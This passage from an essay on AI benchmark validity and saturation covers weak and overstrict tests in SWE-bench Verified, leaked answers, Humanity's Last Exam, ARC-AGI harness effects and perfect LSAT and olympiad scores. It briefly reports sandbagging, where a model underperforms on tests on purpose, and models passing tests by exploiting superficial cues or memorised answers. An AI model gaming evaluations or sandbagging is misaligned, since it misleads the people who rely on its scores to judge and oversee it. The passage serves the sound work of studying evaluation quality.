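In one task, the fix has to convert a password to text before handing it to another program. The original tests use only passwords that are already text, so twenty-five AI-written patches that left out the conversion still passed.

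Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for such gaps systematically. They had a language model write extra tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. Then they had it write faulty patches that still passed, and add tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. Of the 11,041 passing patches that the 30 leading systems had produced, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

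These figures give the value of f in the first table. If the top system could really do 62.2% of the tasks, it was wrongly credited with 16.6 of the remaining 37.8 percentage points, or 44%. The estimate depends on the new tests, which may reject some good patches. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening any test that failed a patch equivalent to the human fix, but they used a vote among three language models to decide which patches were equivalent.

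Akhtar and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2024 in which models exploited superficial cues in multiple-choice questions.

### Obstacles unrelated to the ability

A test can be hard for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a specific output format, which can be difficult for models. They add that complex instructions can hurt weaker models more than stronger ones, making the weaker models look further behind than they are.

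In NeuroCognition's box-searching test of memory and search, GPT-5 did far worse from pictures alone than with a description in words. Nearly all of the apparent room for improvement on the image version came from difficulty reading the picture. If developers later fix a weakness like this, scores may jump to the top of the scale even though the ability being tested has hardly changed.

Reading the picture is an irrelevant obstacle only if the test is supposed to measure memory. For someone who wants a system to find things in photographs, reading the picture is part of what the test should measure.

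Developers can also cause low scores deliberately. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks and includes sandbagging among the newer concerns. Sandbagging is when a developer makes a model underperform on a test. A sandbagged test would stay unsaturated no matter how capable the systems became.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

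Faulty grading and leaked answers both contributed to OpenAI's decision to stop using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created. The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each task had tests that failed before the fix and passed after it, and other tests to check that the fix broke nothing else. Neither set was available to the model. Some of the tests rejected good solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

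OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

#### Tests that rejected correct solutions

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

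- **Tests that were too strict (35.5%).** One task asks for a program to read type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of data a function takes. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. A solution that works but gives the function another name fails.
- **Tests that asked for too much (18.8%).** One human fix had solved three separate problems. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.
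- **Other flaws (5.1%).**

The audit covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible and the other tasks were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score of 80.9% would then be 2.7 points below the maximum, not the 19 points it seemed to be.

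Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of tasks were flawed, partly because the benchmark includes only fixes that maintainers had merged. A merged fix shows that one solution is good, but the tests may still reject other good solutions.

METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated tests. They would have merged a rejected patch on only one of the 27 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The maintainers could turn down a working patch for poor style, so their count may miss some correct solutions that the tests rejected. Still, the review suggests that most failures on the benchmark were the models' own mistakes, at least for models up to 2025.

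#### Signs that models had seen the answers

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, involving the software Django, required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that was not explicitly specified in the task description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared in about Django 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the descriptions and the human fixes, and a second model checked that it had not given away too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

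- GPT-5.2 named the method that the human fix had changed and the condition it had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash Preview had only a task's identification number, and recited details of both the description and the fix.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the effect on their total scores is unknown. The 31 near-impossible tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score rose in six months. Earlier models may also have solved some of these tasks, so this does not prove that memorization caused the rise.

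Faulty tests and leaked answers made each other worse. When a test requires a name that even a good programmer couldn't guess, a system that has seen the fix can still pass, so the task measures memory of the answer. Leaks can therefore push scores above the maximum that faulty tests would otherwise allow.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after a similar audit.

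The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mentions that OpenAI may have a strategic motive for retiring it, since leaked answers can make rivals look better. According to METR, Anthropic's models had led on the benchmark for most of its history. But OpenAI's evidence also covers its own model, and anyone can inspect the tests OpenAI criticises.

OpenAI's audit found tests that were too strict, while Yu and colleagues found tests that were too weak, partly because OpenAI examined tasks that a model had failed and Yu and colleagues examined patches that had passed. Someone who ran only one of these audits would correct the score in only one direction.

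#### How leaks differ from other faults

A weak test accepts wrong answers at a fairly steady rate, but leaked answers can spread. Every discussion of a public benchmark adds to the text that developers may train their next models on. If models memorize nearly all the answers, the benchmark will saturate even if their ability has stopped improving.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how a question stops separating strong systems from weak ones once models have seen it. The useful information then comes from the few hard questions that models have not seen. The average score hides this shift because it weights all questions equally.

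Contamination was a problem before SWE-bench Verified. By 2024 researchers had documented benchmark data leaking into the training data of GPT-4 and Llama 2. Models also did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K's, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. Private test sets are the obvious remedy, but Akhtar and colleagues studied too few of them to tell whether they work.

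### A review of 445 benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified had unusually careful designers, and many benchmarks get less scrutiny. Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened these and passed 522 to 29 experts, who kept 445. In a check on 50 papers, the model caught 89% of the relevant ones, so the review probably missed some relevant papers.

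For each paper, one expert answered a set of questions about the ability it set out to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions. A second reviewer put the answers into standard categories. Bean and colleagues had 46 papers reviewed twice. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

The review led to eight recommendations. It did not study saturation, and the last column of the table applies the mechanisms described above.

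| Recommendation | What the review found | Likely effect on the saturation date |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested | None directly |
| Measure only that ability | 21.1% required a specific output format | Earlier without an obstacle, later without a shortcut |
| Choose representative tasks | 12.3% used only data that was readily available | Later if the missing tasks are harder, earlier if they are easier |
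| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks | None directly, but later if new questions replace the old ones |
| Prepare for leaks | No overall figure | Later |
| Compare models with statistics | 16.0% did | None on scores, but ties become visible sooner |
| Analyse the errors | No overall figure | None directly |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% gave some evidence | None directly |

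Of the recommendations, only preparing for leaks clearly delays saturation. Three others can speed it up or delay it, or affect its timing only under certain conditions. The rest mainly make the result easier to interpret.

The review also found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with an answer key, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it is in an unexpected form. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so these rates may not apply to them.

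### Claims of different breadth

A benchmark can be valid for one claim and invalid for another, so *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) presents this method as three questions for policymakers: what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the exercises in an algebra textbook, or a construct such as mathematical reasoning. They then consider five kinds of validity. Content, criterion and construct validity mean much the same as in psychological testing. External validity is whether the result holds in other settings. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the scores, such as a company replacing staff with a system that can't do their jobs.

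Their main example is GPQA, with three claims that people might base on a high score:

1. **The system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.** This is almost what GPQA measures, so the main issues are whether the questions cover those subjects and whether the result holds for other questions of the kind. Experts wrote the questions, which helps, but they may have neglected some topics.
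2. **The system can answer graduate-level science questions in general.** This also requires evidence that GPQA scores predict other results, such as marks in doctoral qualifying exams. The paper that introduced GPQA has no such evidence.
3. **The system has a general ability to reason.** This requires all five kinds of validity. In particular, someone has to show that GPQA measures reasoning and not just knowledge of science.

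Salaudeen and colleagues considered only the evidence in GPQA's own paper. Later studies show that GPQA Diamond correlates strongly with nearly all other benchmarks, including tests of knowledge. These correlations supply some of the missing evidence, but they do little to show that GPQA Diamond measures reasoning.

GPQA Diamond scores are now close to 100%, which is strong evidence for the first claim. The third claim needs a different kind of evidence, which a few more points on the same test would not provide.

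The framework also applies to estimates of when AI overtakes people. GPQA's designers gave non-experts access to Google but limited their time. Salaudeen and colleagues suspect that the time limit made the questions harder for people in a way unrelated to reasoning. If so, AI would appear to overtake those people sooner than it really did.

Messick treated all evidence about a test as evidence about its construct. Salaudeen and colleagues side with later critics who think this neglects practical uses. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores in college algebra, a university can use them for that purpose even if nobody agrees on what mathematical reasoning is. This approach makes validity easier to establish, but a prediction without a theory may fail for a new kind of system.

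The framework leaves much to judgement, and its creators call their own ratings of GPQA subjective. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adapts the framework, keeping content, construct and external validity, and classes a claim as speculative if the evidence is insufficient on any of the three.

### Four combinations of validity and saturation

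For any particular claim, a benchmark may be valid or invalid, and saturated or not.

| | Saturated | Unsaturated |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | The best systems have the ability at the level tested. Their order is unclear, and so is how far they exceed the test. | Failures reflect real limits, and clear differences in score reflect real differences in ability. |
| **Invalid** | The best systems get top marks on these tasks. They may or may not have the ability. | Low scores may come from obstacles or bad grading, and high ones from shortcuts or leaks. |

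GSM8K is close to being both valid and saturated. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, though leaks have probably raised the scores. Akhtar and colleagues consider it a good sign when a valid benchmark saturates, because systems may have mastered the task. Leading models still make some errors on elementary word problems, which shows that mastery need not mean perfect reliability. GSM8K scores are much weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general than of grade-school maths performance.

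In June 2026, the corrected version of FrontierMath was probably a valid and unsaturated test of hard mathematics with checkable answers. Claude Fable 5 scored well above GPT-5.5 on the benchmark's hardest problems, so it was reasonable to conclude that Claude Fable 5 was better at them and that both models could still improve. This is the only one of the four cases in which the formulas for saturation dates can forecast both a score and an ability.

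If the answer key to the Hundred Sums leaked, a system that had memorised it, mistakes included, would score 100% whether or not it could add. Only new sums would show whether it could, because a top score on an invalid test is not evidence that a system lacks ability. Saturation itself does not make a test invalid. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, it weakens the inference from small differences in score to meaningful differences in capability.

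At 80.9%, SWE-bench Verified looked unsaturated, but it was not a valid measure of programming ability among the best systems. A forecaster who trusted it might have concluded that progress in programming was slowing, when much of the remaining gap to 100% may have come from faulty tests. Another might have taken 80.9% as the share of bugs like those in the benchmark that AI could fix, although about a fifth of the leading systems' passing patches were wrong. The benchmark still separated strong systems from weak ones, since a model that scored 20% was surely worse than one that scored 80%.

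Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which case applies. To find out, they can test the systems on new questions of the same kind, examine a sample of both passes and failures, and compare the results with actual work, as METR did.

### Whether better validity delays saturation

Akhtar and colleagues found some evidence that more valid benchmarks take longer to saturate. In their sample, the 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems were more saturated than the 20 without. But the 40 were also older, at 51.5 months on average against 30.9, and people have had more time to find fault with old benchmarks. The list of problems also combines leaks, which hasten saturation, with wrong answer keys, which hold scores down, so a single comparison cannot separate the two effects.

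Repairing a benchmark and scoring the same systems again gives a clearer answer, because the systems' abilities stay the same.

| Repair | Change in score | Effect on saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified | Top system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% | Later |
| Corrected answers in FrontierMath | All models rose | Earlier |
| Description in words added to the box-searching test | GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 | Earlier |

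Errors in FrontierMath's original answer key would have kept even a flawless mathematician's score far below 100%. Correcting them made the test more valid and allowed it to saturate. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest problems.

How long a benchmark takes to saturate can be a poor guide to its validity, as two extreme examples show. A Hundred Sums with a perfect answer key would be a valid test of simple arithmetic, but any system with a calculator would saturate it on the first day. If someone filled in the key at random, no system could do well without seeing it, so the test would stay unsaturated for decades even though it measured nothing.

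How long a valid benchmark lasts before it saturates depends mainly on how hard its tasks are and how fast the ability grows. But making tasks harder does not improve their grading. Yu and colleagues found weak tests about as often in SWE-bench Pro, where the best system scored 46%, as in SWE-bench Verified, where the best scored 79%.

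## What harder successor tests show

When leading systems approach the maximum score on a test, researchers often replace it with a harder one, and scores fall. The new test may measure the same ability at a higher level or a different ability. Scores would fall at first in either case, so how they recover is better evidence of what the new test measures than the initial drop.

### Why new tests start low

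Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected them from experts in many fields. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), HLE's makers checked the difficulty of proposed questions on leading language models before human experts reviewed them. Scale AI says auditors also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model scored 8% at release.

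If designers keep only the questions that current models fail, those models will start near zero however capable they are. Suppose experts propose 1,000 questions, and a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 400 correctly and no chance on the other 600. It tries each question once and gets about 200 right, which the designers discard. If it then retries the remaining 800, it will get about 100 right, or 12.5%, because about 200 of them are questions it could have answered but happened to miss. Its score has risen from zero even though the model hasn't improved. An equally capable model with a 50% chance on each of a different 400, spread evenly over the original pool, would score about 20% on the same 800 questions and look better than the model used for screening.

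Screening also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question stays in. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have wrong keys, and models solve half of the other 950. The designers then keep 475 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 9.5% unless human reviewers catch the errors.

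CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, illustrates how much question selection can change scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the 30 of the test's 70 questions that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both still solve the other 30 every time, they would score 84% and 78% on the full test. In that case, selection lowers both scores and nearly doubles the gap between them, although neither model's knowledge of physics has changed.

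A low starting score is therefore weak evidence that models lack an ability, but failures on easy questions are stronger evidence. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find simple. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a prompt. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text. This looks like a separate weakness, but Kelly and colleagues chose prompts partly for the "shock value" of a failure, so their figures do not show how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

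### Humanity's Last Exam and its revision

Scores on HLE rose quickly, although its name suggests that it would be the last academic test AI needed. In April 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) listed a best score of 18.6% on the questions without images. By early 2026, the best score on the public leaderboard was about 38%, according to *Watson & Holmes*. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists scores of 52% to 55% for leading models from February to April 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, again with tools.

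These scores do not all measure the same thing. A model without tools must recall facts and reason from them, while a model with tools can look facts up on the web or run code to do calculations. Part of the rise from 8% to 74.2% therefore comes from letting models use tools. Someone who wants an AI system to answer research questions will care more about the score with tools, but that score is weaker evidence of what the model knows.

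HLE's ceiling is also uncertain. After the release, Scale AI paid people to report faulty questions until 21 March 2025, and the makers later revised the test more thoroughly. If a tenth of the original answers were wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 would be about 16 points from the ceiling rather than 26.

The revised test, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, the makers cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities. When Artificial Analysis ran the test without tools in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Comparing these results with the original HLE scores would mix the effects of different questions, tools and models.

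HLE-Diamond has a reasoning half and a knowledge half, which allow a small check on the single-scale account. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but Opus 5.5 scored 58% on knowledge and GPT-6 Astra 50%. If one capability determined both scores and the two halves were equally discriminating, an eight-point gap in knowledge should come with a gap of five or six points in reasoning. With only 500 questions in each half, chance could explain why there was no gap in reasoning.

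A larger reversal involves Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, 31 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Artificial Analysis found that it led all the models tested on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical tasks done by typing commands. Terminal-Bench has only 66 tasks, so Kimi's lead may be luck. But if capability were a single scale, Opus 5.5 should have been clearly ahead on both tests, unless Terminal-Bench barely distinguishes models that far apart.

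### Successors to SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best scores in Yu and colleagues' data are 79% on Verified and 46% on Pro. These scores may come from different systems, so they show the best performance on each test, not necessarily how one model did on both.

Scores could fall 33 points from Verified to Pro because Pro is harder, even if it tests no new ability. If both tests had ARC-AGI's discrimination of 0.21, Pro would be about seven index points harder than Verified, or six months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. With WeirdML's discrimination of 0.08, the gap would be about 19 points, or 16 months of progress. Leaked answers may also have raised scores on Verified, which would make the difference in difficulty look larger than it is.

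FrontierCode 2.0, a newer private test from the software company Cognition, has 132 tasks that require changes to real open-source projects. A system gets credit only if a maintainer could merge the change, so the test covers the maintainer's review, which Verified left out. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 46%, according to Artificial Analysis. The best score Yu and colleagues recorded on Pro was also 46%, but the two figures are not comparable. A system could improve on FrontierCode by writing cleaner code even if it fixed no more bugs.

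### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019, and ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, now runs the series. One successor test keeps the original format, and another abandons it.

#### Version 1

Each task in version 1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the rule is that the largest shape turns red. The tasks require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and counting, and people take about 30 seconds per task on average.

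The best entry in a 2020 contest scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits the later breakthrough to systems that adapt or reason while working on a task, and reports that models without step-by-step reasoning still do poorly on version 1. Their poor results would be odd if better general knowledge and language skills raised every ability equally.

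#### Version 2

Version 2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids. Its tasks combine several rules or require the solver to apply them in sequence, and people need about five minutes for each. The aims listed in Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) include having fewer tasks that trivial methods can solve and a wider useful range of scores. The designers therefore meant it to be a harder and more valid test of the same ability.

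OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on version 2 in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

#### Version 3

Version 3, from March 2026, consists of small computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to try actions, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019 and says that success requires new capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. So by the designers' description, version 3 measures something that the earlier versions left out. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%,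 and GPT-5.4 had 0.2%.

Those scores are not the share of games the models won. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the system took with a human baseline, the number taken by a fairly efficient human player:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)².

A level the system does not finish scores zero, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A system that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%.

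ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two of about ten people finished each one on their first attempt. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from logs of people playing the public games that the average tester would score 48% under the formula, so a score well below 100% can still be better than an ordinary person's.

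### How much the setup matters

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had two very different scores on the same private ARC-AGI-3 games. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, called the provider adapter, uses the developer's own software to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks.

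| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model played almost perfectly at every effort setting when its reasoning was preserved, but in the standard setup, where it wasn't, the score depended heavily on effort. The games were the same in both setups, so the near-perfect play shows that the model could work out their rules. It must have lost most of its points in the standard setup because it had difficulty keeping or rebuilding what it had worked out.

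OpenAI had found the same problem in July with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, and it also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra confirm the effect.

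ARC Prize kept the setup simple partly because it had concluded that harness software can contain its designers' solutions, which help only with certain games. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. When OpenAI published its higher scores, ARC Prize replied that one shared setup keeps comparisons between companies fair, The Decoder reports.

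That objection is weaker against the provider adapter, because OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products and did not design them for these games. ARC Prize now reports both results. It believes a future system with human-level general intelligence should also be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

Which score to use depends on what someone wants to claim. People who took the test remembered their earlier thoughts, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison between GPT-6 Astra and humans. The standard score is a better measure of whether a model can keep track of a long task by writing notes, and it lets developers compete under the same rules. It measures at least two abilities, and success requires both. If the adapter score reflects how well GPT-6 Astra works out the games, its standard score of 62.7% mainly reflects its weaker ability, note-keeping.

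The setup can determine which company seems to be ahead. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. With the provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

In its launch-day analysis, ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so figures like this one are less reliable than the two main scores.

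### What fast progress on a new test shows

The item response curve can be used to check whether general progress alone could explain these rises. If capability grows by 14 index points a year, the change in a test's score over a known period implies the test's discrimination. This value is about 0.31 for a test that saturates in one year and about 0.10 for one that takes three.

| Test | First score | Later score | Months between | Discrimination needed |
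|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 8% | 74.2% (with tools) | 22 | 0.14 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 95.8% | 18 | 0.31 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.5% | 79% | 8 | 0.71 |

Scores on HLE and ARC-AGI-2 rose at an ordinary pace for benchmarks. The curve for ARC-AGI-2 gives an expected score of 29% in December 2025, not far below the 37.6% that Claude Opus 4.5 achieved. The single-scale account can treat both as harder tests that systems reached on schedule. To fit that account, ARC-AGI-3 would have to be more than three times as discriminating as ARC-AGI. Its squared scoring explains some of this, because a small gain in efficiency produces a larger gain in score. But taking the square root of both scores as a rough correction only lowers the required discrimination to about 0.5.

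#### Evidence of targeted training

Even when scores rise at the usual pace, general progress may not be the cause. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have trained for the first two versions of the benchmark, deliberately or not. A model generates new puzzles of the same kind, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, it may have trained on puzzles that closely resemble those in the private test.

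ARC Prize believes something like this happened. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on version 2, the prompt contained numbers but did not mention colours or the name of the test. The model still used the colour ARC assigns to each number in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. This is good evidence that its training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

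Contest results are stronger evidence that targeted work can raise these scores without general capability. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% on version 2 with a 4-billion-parameter model that was trained on synthetic puzzles and adapted further during the test. A few months earlier, o3 had scored 3%, though it was far more capable at almost everything else. The contest used a different private set of puzzles, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If capability were a single scale, the small model could not rank above o3 on this test and below it on nearly all others.

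*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's best score on version 2 rose to 91.25% in December 2026. The best entry on version 3, from the team Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. The team had won a preview contest on a few early games in August 2025 with 12.58%. A system built for one kind of puzzle can thus come close to the best general models on it, so a high score alone is poor evidence of broad ability.

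Version 3's designers tried to make such preparation less useful. They released only 25 public games, kept 110 private, and made the private games harder and different from the public ones. They also aim to keep specially prepared systems off the official leaderboard. However, outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data, and a developer could have generated thousands of practice games without telling anyone.

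#### Evidence of general progress

Some of the ability that ARC-AGI-3 requires was present before scores on the test reflected it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official setup, but OpenAI says it had finished Pokémon FireRed and won a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. Both games have instructions and familiar conventions that ARC-AGI-3 lacks, but they also require planning far ahead and keeping track of what has already happened. A forecaster who took the low score as proof that the model could not learn unfamiliar games would have underestimated it.

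The setup cannot explain the whole rise, because scores in the standard setup also went from 0.5% to 79%. Models may have become better at writing useful notes, a skill that would help with many kinds of long task. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used its own compact notation to record object positions, the rules and the remaining steps of its plan. If developers improved this skill for programming or office work, progress on the games would be a side effect. The skill might not carry over to other work if they trained models on similar games.

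Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks the model's use of explicit symbols to represent a game is a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key open question is how robust that ability is, and he expects the model to fail many open-ended tasks. ARC Prize likewise says its games, unlike most real situations, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence.

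Targeted training and general progress probably both contributed. The history of version 2 fits either explanation, and the contest entries show that targeted training can work. For version 3, steady growth along one scale is too slow to explain the improvement, so developers must have removed a particular obstacle or improved a particular ability. This favours the construct-specific account but does not support its prediction that a test of a new ability may stay unsaturated for years. The ability improved within months once developers had a test that exposed the weakness and a way to check solutions automatically.

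## Measuring AI after it reaches the top score

AI systems have earned perfect scores on two tests used to identify exceptional people, the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such a score is good evidence of a person's ability in law or mathematics, but weaker evidence of a machine's. Once several systems have a perfect score, the test can't measure further progress.

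### Perfect scores on the LSAT and the olympiad

American law schools use the LSAT to select students. The top score is 180, and the median among people admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models an official test from April 2025, with 50 questions on logical reasoning and 27 on reading comprehension. The models could not have seen the questions, because their training data ended before that month.

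Ku varied the prompt and the order of the answer choices, and had each model answer every question five times. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 77 for the six stronger models.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to act as an LSAT expert | Told to give only a letter | Answers shuffled | First of five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 77 | 76 | 74 | 76 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 76 |
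| GPT-5 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 75 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76 | 74 | 74 | 76 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 74 | 76 | 75 | 75 |
| QwQ-32B | 71 | 72 | 72 | 73 | 72 |

Three of the 30 runs were perfect, partly by luck. Kimi K2 Thinking answered 97.2% of 1,037 questions from older LSATs correctly, and at that rate it would get all 77 questions right about one time in nine (0.972^77 ≈ 0.11). But the official scoring table also gives 180, the top score, for one missed question, so 14 of the 30 runs would have earned it.

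Changing the prompt or the order of the answers did not meaningfully affect the stronger models' scores. Taking a majority vote over five samples added less than two points on the older questions. Turning off step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect, lowering GPT-5's score on those questions from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%. But reasoning at length was not enough for a high score. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got only 53% and 56% on the 2025 test with the plain prompt.

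At the olympiad, contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* reports that two systems, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note 3.0, scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026 under the same official grading as the human contestants. A year earlier, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35. Lucky guesses earn little when graders read the whole proof, so a perfect score here is harder to explain away than one on a multiple-choice test, though it covers only six problems.

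### Whether the scores predict the same things for AI

Ku cites decades of research on human students in which LSAT scores were the best single predictor of first-year law school grades. Nearly everyone who applies to law school can remember last week's lecture, notice when they have misunderstood an assignment and keep working on an essay for days. Applicants differ little in these abilities, so the LSAT can predict their grades without measuring them. An AI system may lack one of these abilities and still score 180.

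Researchers could test whether the prediction holds for AI by having systems with top LSAT scores sit first-year law exams and having professors grade the answers alongside those of students with the same scores. Comparing the six stronger models with one another would reveal little, since their scores are so close that chance largely determines their order. Ku cautions that performance on legal tasks with written answers may differ substantially.

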